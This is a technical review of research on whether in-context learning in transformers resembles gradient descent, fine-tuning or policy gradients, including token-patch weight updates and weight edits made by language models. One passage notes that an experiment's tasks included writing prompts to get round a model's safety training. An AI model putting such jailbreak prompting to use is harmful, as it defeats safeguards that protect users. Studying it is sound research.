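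Shen and colleagues observed that the sensitivity of the trained copies fell during training. A model processes its prompt only once, so the natural comparison is a single pass of training, as in Dai and colleagues' experiment. The measured gap is good evidence that in-context learning doesn't work like training to convergence, but it doesn't rule out a similarity to single-pass training.

### Three measures of the output

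For the main comparison, Shen and colleagues used the AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE datasets. In CB and RTE, the task is to decide whether one text follows from another. They put one, two, four or eight examples in the prompt and fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-7B on the same examples for 200 epochs (passes through the data), at four learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0005. They computed the loss only on the label, given the input. They repeated everything with three random selections of examples.

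Besides training all the weights, the researchers tried to train just the smaller model that a transformer might contain. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the starting weights of this smaller linear model are part of the value matrix, so the researchers trained only the value matrix of one layer. They picked the layer at random, either from the last four of LLaMA's 32 layers or from layers 16 to 20.

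They compared the outputs in three ways:

- Accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if the right label is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.
- Token overlap, the share of the ten most probable tokens that two models have in common.
- Overlap cosine similarity, the cosine between the two models' probabilities for the shared tokens, divided by the square root of the number of top-ten tokens that they don't share. If they share all ten, there is no division.

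In-context learning and fine-tuning differed consistently in accuracy, overlap and cosine similarity, whether fine-tuning changed the whole model or a single value matrix. Shen and colleagues plot the overlap and cosine results as curves without listing the values. Accuracy was sometimes similar even when the other two measures differed clearly. With one example, on each dataset one version of fine-tuning nearly matched the accuracy of in-context learning, but the version differed between datasets. Adding a second example usually helped in-context learning more than fine-tuning. On AGNews with eight examples, the gap was about the same for four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

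The two overlap measures can be low even when two models give the same answer for any practical purpose. Suppose both models give "positive" a probability of 99% but share no other token in their top ten. Their token overlap is 0.1 and their overlap cosine similarity is 1/√9, or 0.33. Training on labels alone does little to constrain which tokens come second to tenth, so low scores are to be expected. They still refute exact equivalence, which requires all the probabilities to match, but they can't show how much the two methods differ in what they learn about the task.

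The accuracy results are easier to interpret. In-context learning gains more from a second example than fine-tuning does, which suggests that it makes better use of a few examples. Dai and colleagues found something similar on film reviews, where fine-tuning barely improved on the zero-shot model. If attention takes gradient steps on the examples, those steps must use something that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. A simpler possibility is that the model can already sort news by topic and needs the examples mostly to identify the task and the label words.

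### Was the fine-tuning a fair stand-in?

A defender of the gradient-descent explanation could reply that 200 epochs of training on a handful of examples is a poor substitute for a few implicit gradient steps. The fine-tuned copy has probably memorised the labels by then, so its probabilities reflect memorisation as much as learning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some earlier comparisons used one epoch, or two to five, so researchers don't agree on how much fine-tuning to use in the comparison.

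The number of steps isn't absurd. If every layer of LLaMA-7B took one step, a forward pass would contain 32, and Fu and colleagues found single layers in regression transformers that made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. But the hypothesis doesn't require training until the loss stops falling. A fairer test would record the similarity after every step and use the highest value, and the reply would fail if that value were also low.

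The reply about sub-models is stronger. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search all the subsets of weights. The 32 value matrices alone have more than four billion subsets, and the researchers tried a few single matrices.

Training a value matrix also has a deeper problem, because even a transformer built to perform gradient descent would fail this test too. In the hand-built layer, the value matrix stores the linear model's weights only to compute the examples' errors. If we replaced them with the updated weights and removed the examples from the prompt, the layer would have no errors to compute, and its prediction would change only if we also updated the query's placeholder. The simulated linear model exists mostly in the transformer's activations, which fine-tuning can't change directly.

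The experiments refute the claim that in-context learning in LLaMA-7B is equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning to convergence. But Dai and colleagues had proposed something closer to a single pass over the key and value matrices, and Shen and colleagues didn't include that in their output comparison.

### Training on the activations instead of the labels

In *IA2*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2025), two of whom also worked on the LLaMA-7B study, fine-tuned the newer Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models on a set of examples until convergence. They then compared the attention outputs of the fine-tuned models with those of the original models given the same examples in the prompt. Alignment was poor, especially in the middle layers, and better near the first and last layers, where the researchers expect a model to process tokens more individually.

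They then trained the model in a different way. They recorded its attention outputs with examples in the prompt, removed the examples, and adjusted the weights until the outputs were about the same without them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labels followed. With four examples, Qwen3-4B-Base had these results, averaged over five sets of examples:

| Task | Measure | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning on labels | Activation training, then labels |
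|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | accuracy | 85.4% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| SST2 | calibration error | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| AGNews | accuracy | 30.0% | 27.9% | 31.8% |
| AGNews | calibration error | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| StrategyQA | accuracy | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.4% |
| StrategyQA | calibration error | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On AGNews, ordinary fine-tuning left a gap of 52 percentage points, while putting the same examples in the prompt left a gap of 13. This supports the suspicion that training to convergence on a few labels mostly makes the model more confident. On a set of science questions with scrambled answer letters, however, fine-tuning scored slightly higher than prompting, at 88.3% against 87.7%.

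Training on activations changed the attention matrices only by low-rank updates, yet it brought the models much closer to in-context learning than training on labels alone did. A modest weight change can evidently reproduce a good part of the examples' effect. Activation training finds this change using targets from a model that has read the prompt, so the targets already reflect that effect. Gradient descent on the labels doesn't find it, at least not when it runs to convergence.

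### Does the update grow with the error?

Another testable property of gradient descent is that surprising examples should change later predictions more than expected ones, because they produce larger error signals.

People show a similar effect, called structural priming. Someone who has just heard "gave a book to the child" is more likely to use that construction instead of "gave the child a book". The effect is stronger when the construction is unusual for the verb. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found a similar effect in language models. This is consistent with gradient descent, but also with many other kinds of learning. For example, a Bayesian learner also revises its beliefs more after a surprise.

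In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error signal inside Llama models. They gave the models several sentences with the same verb and construction, recorded the activations at the verb of the last sentence, and averaged them over ten such prompts. They then added this average, a "steering vector", to the activations for a new sentence given without a prompt. In Llama-2-13B, vectors from layer 15 onwards moved the model towards the construction in the original prompts for all 22 verbs.

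An error-driven update should be largest for verbs that rarely take the "to the child" form. Instead, vectors from verbs that often take this form pushed the model further towards it than vectors from verbs that rarely do. Zhou and colleagues could recover an error signal from the vectors, but the model didn't use it in its later output. These results are evidence against error-driven learning only to the extent that the vectors capture what the prompt does, and they leave out any attention to the prompt itself.

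### Scores in the prompt and policy gradients

The closest numerical match in a recent comparison comes from a different kind of prompt, which gives a model eight of its own earlier answers to the same input, each with a score, and asks for a better one. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, compared the effect of these prompts with that of REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from reinforcement learning that changes the weights to make each output more probable in proportion to its score.

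Like von Oswald and colleagues, they start with hand-built weights. Each example is a token (yᵢ, rᵢ), where yᵢ is a vector representing the output and rᵢ is its score. If the key contains only the score and the value contains only the output, linear attention changes the query's vector h to

h + (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ

Now suppose the model scores every possible output by its dot product with h. The gradient of output i's log-probability with respect to h is then yᵢ − ȳ, where ȳ is the average output vector under the model's current probabilities. A REINFORCE step taken directly on h gives

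h + (η/N) (Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ − ȳ Σᵢ rᵢ)

The gradient step and the attention formula agree exactly if the scores sum to zero, which subtracting their average ensures. Scores of 61 and 78 become −8.5 and 8.5 when centred, so the gradient step moves h away from the first output and towards the second. The attention formula with uncentred scores moves h towards both. Kaneko and Baldwin put raw scores in their prompts, and real models have a learned output matrix, so they claim only a structural analogy for real models.

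The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights, on two tasks that involved improving prompts and two that involved writing prompts to get round a model's safety training. The rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its log-probability was between 0.44 and 0.74. Shuffling the scores among the outputs reduced the correlation to about zero, so the models do use the scores. As the number of examples, N, rose from 2 to 32, the changes in log-probability shrank roughly as 1/N, as expected if a softmax divides attention among the examples.

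A small set of attention heads seems to account for much of the correlation between scores and probability changes. In these heads, the dot product of key and query rose with the score. Multiplying their outputs by 1.5 raised the correlation by 15 to 23%, and halving them lowered it by 31 to 42%. The same changes to random heads changed it by less than 5%.

Kaneko and Baldwin took one REINFORCE step on the same eight outputs and compared the resulting changes in the outputs' log-probabilities with the changes caused by the prompt. The cosine similarity between the two sets of changes was above 0.45 for every model and task. At a learning rate of 0.00001, it averaged 0.55 with eight outputs and 0.51 with four. Learning rates ten times higher or lower gave averages between 0.41 and 0.53.

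These values are far above the cosines of 0.2 to 0.3 for attention outputs in GPT models, but the two sets of cosines aren't comparable. The vectors here have only eight entries, and if both methods make every output more probable, the cosine is positive whatever the scores are. For example, the changes (1, 2) and (2, 1) rank two outputs in opposite orders but have a cosine of 0.8. A model may well raise the probability of any text it has just read.

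Even without such a shared shift, any two methods that favour high scores will agree to some extent. The correlations between scores and in-context changes average 0.58. If a REINFORCE step changed the log-probabilities in proportion to the centred scores, we would expect its cosine with the in-context changes to be at most about 0.58. The measured cosine of 0.55 therefore requires only that both methods make better-scoring outputs more probable, which the prompt explicitly asked the model to do.

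## Exact weight changes that reproduce the context in every layer

Dherin and colleagues look for the implicit weight update in the MLP that follows attention in each block, rather than in attention itself. In *Learning without training*, published in July 2025 and revised in June 2026, they show that for any one query, a small change to an MLP matrix has exactly the same effect as the context. This holds for ordinary transformers of any depth, including those with softmax attention. The match is much closer than the one between attention and fine-tuning in GPT models, where cosine similarities were 0.2 to 0.3, but it is hardly evidence for gradient descent because it would hold whatever the attention layer did.

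### The token-patch

At the query's position, the context can affect the MLP only through the vector that attention passes to it. Call this vector a when the model reads the query alone, and a_C when it reads the context first. The MLP begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W and adding a constant, and everything it does afterwards depends only on the result. To reproduce the effect of the context, a weight change ΔW therefore has to satisfy

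(W + ΔW)a = Wa_C

which means that ΔW must turn a into W(a_C − a). This matrix does so:

ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². Dherin and colleagues call it the token-patch. It exists whenever a isn't zero and, like the weight change from one training example, it is an outer product of two vectors.

For example, let W = [1 2; 0 1], a = (1, 1) and a_C = (2, 0). With the context, the MLP computes Wa_C = (2, 0). The context changes the input by (1, −1), which W turns into (−1, −1), so the token-patch is

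ΔW = ½ (−1, −1)(1, 1)ᵀ = [−0.5 −0.5; −0.5 −0.5]

The patched matrix is [0.5 1.5; −0.5 0.5]. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (2, 0), the same result as with the context.

Other changes work too, since we can add to the token-patch any matrix that turns a into zero. In the example, [−1 0; −1 0] would also do. Dherin and colleagues prove that the token-patch is the smallest such change, measured by the sum of its squared entries, which is 1 here and 2 for the alternative. It is the smallest because any part of a row at right angles to a would add to the sum without affecting the result. The smallest matrix therefore has the form λaᵀ, where the condition on a determines the vector λ. Since its rows are all multiples of aᵀ, the patch doesn't change the effect of W on vectors at right angles to a.

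The formula can also replace only part of the context, such as the solved examples. In that case, a is the attention output computed from the rest of the prompt.

Dherin and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier proof that changing the attention matrices of a linear transformer can't exactly reproduce a prompt's effect unless the layer gets extra bias terms. The MLP needs no extra terms, but its weight change is exact for only one query.

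### Residual connections and deeper stacks

In a real transformer, the vector from attention also bypasses the MLP and is added to its output, because every layer adds to the residual stream. The token-patch corrects the MLP's computation but not this second path, so the block's output would still lack a_C − a. Dherin and colleagues add this vector to the MLP's final bias, the constant term in its output. In the example, the bias changes by (1, −1).

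The result extends to a stack of blocks by induction. The query enters the first block as the same vector with or without the context. Once that block is patched, its output for the query without the context equals the original block's output with the context. The second block therefore receives the same query vector in both cases, so the same two formulas give its patches, and so on up to the last block.

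The second block's attention therefore computes its vector a from a state that already includes the effect of the context in the first block, but with no context tokens to attend to. Running the original model on the query alone would give a different vector.

To check the theorem, Dherin and colleagues trained a transformer with ten blocks and eight heads per layer on regression tasks with two-dimensional inputs. The patched model without the examples matched the original model with them to about 10⁻⁶, roughly the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. Since the algebra is exact, a larger difference would have meant a mistake in the proof or the code. The experiment doesn't test any hypothesis about how the network learns.

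### A loss for any sequence of weights

Dherin and colleagues connect the patches to gradient descent by adding the context one token at a time. Let aᵢ be the attention output after the first i tokens, and Wᵢ the patched matrix that reproduces their effect. The next token changes this matrix by

Wᵢ₊₁ − Wᵢ = W₀(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is a gradient step with learning rate 1/‖a‖² on the loss

Lᵢ(W) = trace(ΔᵢᵀW), with Δᵢ = W₀(aᵢ − aᵢ₊₁)aᵀ

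The trace multiplies each entry of Δᵢ by the matching entry of W and adds up the products. The loss is therefore linear in W, and its gradient is Δᵢ at every W.

Any sequence of additive changes is gradient descent on suitably chosen linear losses, as Dherin and colleagues concede. Suppose a single weight goes from 0 to 5 and then to −3. With a learning rate of 1, the first change is a gradient step on the loss −5w, and the second is a gradient step on the loss 8w. This works even if the numbers came from rolling dice. A linear loss has no minimum unless it is constant, and each of these losses applies to only one step. The losses are also computed from the changes they are supposed to explain, so we can't use them to predict what the model will do.

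The sequence of weights isn't unique either. Dherin and colleagues describe a second one, in which they remove tokens from the front of the prompt one at a time and patch W after each removal to keep the output the same. Both sequences start from W₀ and end with a matrix that gives the right output for the query, but the matrices in between generally differ. In the second sequence, each step multiplies the current matrix by a factor that depends on the removed token. Both sequences describe the same forward pass, so we can't single out either as the path the model really follows.

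In Dherin and colleagues' regression experiments, the changes from Wᵢ to Wᵢ₊₁ became smaller as the model read more examples. They compare this with gradient descent converging, but averaging would have the same effect. If a softmax head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens, the tenth token gets a tenth of the weight and the hundredth gets a hundredth, so later tokens change the average less. This would also happen in an untrained network that has nothing to converge to.

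The theorem doesn't depend on attention. Dherin and colleagues point out that it also holds for a recurrent network followed by an MLP, or for any other layer that can take a context. It therefore can't be evidence of what attention in particular has learned to do. They see this generality as a strength, and it is one for a theory of how context affects an MLP.

### The patch already contains the answer

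Gradient descent computes a weight change from the examples and then applies it to new queries. But we can compute the token-patch only after running the model on the query *with* the examples, because its formula contains a_C, which comes from that run. For the prompt that ends with "The ending is superb. Sentiment:", attention has to use the solved reviews to make "positive" more likely before we can calculate the patch, which then stores the result. The patch would store the effect of wrongly labelled reviews, or any other vector we put in place of a_C, just as accurately.

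The patch also changes with the query. Suppose a second query in the two-dimensional example has a = (1, 0) without the context and a_C = (2, 0) with it. The MLP should compute (2, 0), but the first query's patch gives (0.5, −0.5). The second query needs its own patch, [1 0; 0 0]. One round of gradient descent on the examples, by contrast, produces the same weight change for both queries.

### When the patch is a least-squares step

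For special attention weights, the patch does correspond to a gradient step on a task loss. Dherin and colleagues give such weights for linear attention. A small case based on the one-step construction of von Oswald and colleagues shows how this can happen. The tokens, keys and queries are the same as in that construction, but the value matrix is

W_V = [0 0; 0 η/N]

which keeps only the rescaled target. The layer therefore adds w₁·x to the last entry of the query's token (x, 0), where w₁ holds the weights after one gradient step from zero. So a = (x, 0) and a_C = (x, w₁·x). Let the MLP's first matrix simply read the last entry, W = (0, …, 0, 1). The token-patch is then

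ΔW = (w₁·x)(x, 0)ᵀ / ‖x‖²

This is the part of w₁ that points in the direction of the query. In the earlier example with the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the gradient step gave w₁ = (1, −0.5). The patch for the query (1, 1) is (0.25, 0.25, 0), which predicts 0.5, and the patch for the query (1, 0) is (1, 0, 0), which predicts 1. Both predictions match gradient descent. Using the first patch for the second query would predict 0.25 instead of 1.

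Even in this case, the patches differ, but they are all parts of one weight vector, and two queries in different directions are enough to recover it. This suggests a more demanding test than exactness. If the context acts like one round of training on the MLP's first matrix, a single change to that matrix should work for all queries, including those not used to calculate it. Passing the test wouldn't prove gradient descent, because least squares also produces one weight vector for all queries.

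The special case depends entirely on the attention weights, which make the values proportional to the targets. When the starting weights are zero, the targets are the error signals. The token-patch formula only moves the result from the activations into the MLP weights.

### Comparing the patch with fine-tuning

Dherin and colleagues also compared the implicit update with real training. They used a single-block transformer pretrained on regression with two-dimensional inputs. For a new task, they fine-tuned only the MLP's first matrix with stochastic gradient descent, one example at a time. They then calculated the token-patch for the same examples when they were placed in the context.

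In the first version of the paper, the loss on a test query, averaged over 100 trials, fell similarly for both methods as the number of examples grew. The revised version uses a tuned learning rate and compares the weight changes themselves. It plots the cosine between the two updates, which the text describes as "highly aligned" without giving values. This is a more direct comparison than that of Dai and colleagues, who never compared the weight changes in their GPT models.

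A high cosine is easier to reach here than in a language model, however. For two outer products uaᵀ and gcᵀ, the cosine is

cos(u, g) · cos(a, c)

so we can look at the two factors separately. The vectors a and c are inputs to the MLP. Every token in these tasks consists of only three numbers, two for the input and one for the target, so the MLP's inputs probably vary in just a few directions. In three dimensions, two random directions have an average cosine of 0.5 if we ignore the sign, compared with about 0.02 for vectors with 2,000 entries. The vectors u and g describe the change at the MLP's hidden units. The model outputs a single number, so fine-tuning always changes those units in a way that raises or lowers that number. Any two updates that move the prediction in the right direction may therefore look fairly similar.

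The comparison lacks a control that would show how much of the alignment comes from these sources. One such control would be an untrained model, which scored about as high as a trained one in Deutch and colleagues' experiments. Another would be fine-tuning on the same inputs with shuffled targets. If the cosine stayed high in either case, a high cosine wouldn't be evidence that the context acts like training on the task.

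The comparison with fine-tuning also used only one block, although the researchers checked the exact identity in ten. A single block has no higher blocks for a back-propagated gradient to depend on, so the comparison avoids the layer-causality problem that arises in GPT models, but it can't show whether the alignment would hold in a stack.

### Patches in modern language models

Many current models have no bias at the end of the MLP, so the original formula can't correct the residual path. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, published in November 2025 and presented at ICML 2026, finds other places for that correction:

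- In Llama and Falcon models, it goes into the MLP's last matrix, as another outer product.
- In Gemma models, the MLP's output passes through a normalisation with a learned scale for each entry, and the correction changes these scales.
- In models with several alternative MLPs, called experts, each active expert takes a share.
- In GPT-J, attention and the MLP work side by side, so the context doesn't reach the MLP's input within a block, and only its output needs a patch.

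The construction can fail if the block ends in a normalisation with fixed scales. The normalisation limits the length of its output, so changing the weights before it cannot reproduce an arbitrarily large effect of the context.

The researchers tested the patches on Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion weights and on Falcon-7B. One prompt asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. They ran the model on the prompt and recorded every block's output, then removed the prompt and calculated the patches from the lowest block up, recalculating them for each new token. With 32-bit numbers, the patched Gemma model always chose the same next token as the original model did with the prompt. With the less precise 16-bit numbers that are common in practice, agreement fell to 87.5%, because changing the scales involves dividing by numbers close to zero. A version that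 puts most of the correction into a matrix restored agreement to 100%. The method also worked when the context included an image.

These prompts contain instructions, not solved examples. The robot prompt gives the model no targets, so gradient descent has no task error to reduce, yet the patches are as exact as they would be for a list of labelled film reviews. We therefore can't tell from exactness whether a model is learning from examples or following an instruction.

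The patches don't show where in the network the learning happens either. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* notes that infinitely many updates produce the same output. In principle, the last block alone could absorb the whole context, although this caused numerical problems. Patching only the last few blocks had little effect on accuracy. The researchers patched every block to keep each change small, not because the model's behaviour required it. They list as a limitation that the transformer may not carry out this learning algorithm, even though the context can be stored in its weights.

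### Do the updates in different blocks fit together?

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025) derives the patches for every token position and every block, including blocks that normalise before each layer. Innocenti and Achour trained a five-block transformer on regression, then compared the updates with one another by treating each matrix as one long list of numbers and computing the cosine between two such lists.

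Within each block, they compared the updates for different token positions. The pattern of high and low cosines looked similar from one block to the next. They also compared the updates for the last token, which holds the query, across blocks, but found no particular structure at any point in training.

The result doesn't support the idea that each block takes another gradient step on the same weights. If each block did, we might expect successive updates to be related, as they are in ordinary gradient descent with a small learning rate. But the result isn't strong evidence against the idea either, because each block has its own MLP with its own hidden units. Renumbering one block's hidden units would change the cosine between its update and every other block's without changing what the block does. Blocks could therefore cooperate closely and still have updates with a cosine near zero.

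The consistent pattern within blocks is also less informative than it seems. All the updates in one block have the same vector on the right, the MLP input for the query alone, so it cancels out of the cosine. The cosine then measures only how similar the MLP's inputs at different positions are, relative to the query and after multiplication by W. The residual stream carries much of each token's vector from block to block, so two tokens that are similar in one block will often be similar in the next, whether or not the network is learning by gradient descent.

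### One patch for all queries

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for a single change that replaces a prompt for all queries. Dherin and colleagues had already tried this on regression as a way to compress prompts. The method collects the vectors aᵢ and the context's effects δᵢ = a_C − a for a number of example queries, and chooses the matrix M that minimises

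Σᵢ ‖Maᵢ − Wδᵢ‖²

If the aᵢ vary in every direction, the best matrix is

M = (Σᵢ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

The bias changes by the average of the δᵢ. Mazzawi and colleagues point out that researchers often steer language models with such averages already, and that least squares gives a reason for doing so.

In the two-dimensional example, the weight change must map (1, 1) to (−1, −1) for the first query and (1, 0) to (1, 0) for the second. The matrix M = [1 −2; 0 −1] does both. But some matrix will always fit two linearly independent vectors in two dimensions exactly, even if the context affects them in unrelated ways. The same is true of over a thousand independent vectors in a language model with over a thousand dimensions, so a good fit to the queries used to calculate the fixed patch is little evidence that the patch captures a rule. We can only test that on new queries.

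Mazzawi and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 3 1B. They went through the layers in order, often several times, and added a penalty against large changes. These were some of the results:

| Task | With the prompt | With a fixed patch and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
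| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up an entry in a made-up dictionary of 32 | 100% | 91% |

The patches for arithmetic needed only ten examples. When rewriting toxic sentences, the patched model removed toxicity about as well as the prompted one (6.2% of its output was toxic, against 6.7%), but it preserved the meaning slightly less well.

For some tasks, one change to the weights can replace most of a prompt's effect, but the result for capitals is a reason not to generalise. The prompted model got most of the capitals right, so the patch apparently only had to convey the task, yet it still lost about 40% of the correct answers. The fit may have failed for ordinary reasons, such as too few examples, or because the prompt's effect varied from query to query in a way that no fixed matrix can reproduce. The dictionary patches performed much worse when the question had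 a different format from the one used to calculate them.

Mazzawi and colleagues calculated the fixed patch with a fitting procedure that uses batches and a learning rate, like ordinary training, so even where the patch works, the forward pass didn't produce it. The procedure's targets come from a model that has already read the prompt, as in the activation training of Mishra and colleagues.

### Edited weights in place of examples

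One can also find weights that replace examples without a formula for the context's effect. In November 2026, Skianis and Likas reported in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* that they had given this job to four frontier language models. Each of these "editors" got access to the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, along with 16 solved examples and the exact format of the test questions. The editors could run the small model up to 50 times and change any weight, but they weren't allowed to compute gradients. Nobody told them anything about in-context learning.

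There were six tasks, including antonyms, past tenses, translation into French and adding 7 to a number. The average accuracies of the small model were:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples, original weights | 0.3% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the 16 examples (four methods) | 86.5% to 88.2% |
| Weights edited by a language model (four editors, finished runs) | 88.5% to 93.0% |
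| A single outer-product patch based on Dherin and colleagues' formula | 12.8% |

With edits from unfinished runs included, the editors' averages range from 80.5% to 92.6%. The editors had an advantage over fine-tuning because they already knew the tasks and often wrote extra examples. Three of them scored between 79.5% and 85.8% when limited to the 16 examples.

The low score in the last row isn't surprising, because the theorem guarantees a match for only one query, and here the same patch was used for all of them. The patch scored 59% on capitals but zero on translation and arithmetic. Skianis and Likas caution that the method may work better than their implementation shows.

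In most runs, the editors used a task vector, which is the average change that the examples make to the residual stream at the prompt's last token. Earlier research had found that this vector depends little on the query. The editors often wrote it into the weights by changing a few hidden units of an MLP. Each edited unit has a key k, which is matched against the current vector h, and a value, which here is the task vector v. The unit adds roughly (k·h)²v to the residual stream, so it adds all of v when the match k·h is 1 and about 1% of v when the match is 0.1. One editor changed a median of 8,512 weights out of 494 million.

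These units do little that resembles learning from errors. The key responds mostly to the format of the question, not the task. In the edits that worked, the largest units responded with a median strength of 6.1 to prompts for their own task and 4.0 to prompts for the other tasks, but not at all to ordinary text. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompts as a question and an answer, the accuracy of one editor's versions of the model fell to 13%, while the original model with examples in the prompt still reached 89%. The value is the same for every query, so it can't contain the antonym of each word. The small model must already have stored the antonyms, and the vector makes the model use them.

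The experiment shows that there are weights that can replace the examples, and that some of them are very simple. It doesn't show that attention produces such weights, or anything equivalent to them, when it processes the examples. On most measures, the edited models were no closer to in-context learning than the fine-tuned ones. The edited models gave the same answer as the prompted model on 83 to 85% of the test questions, compared with 81 to 83% for the fine-tuned models.

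Some edits matched or beat in-context learning but worked in a very different way. On the two arithmetic tasks, the edited Llama-3.2-1B models answered every question correctly, while the original model with examples in the prompt scored 83.4% and 80.6%. But the edits and the examples changed the residual stream in nearly orthogonal directions, with a cosine of 0.01 on one task and 0.00 on the other.
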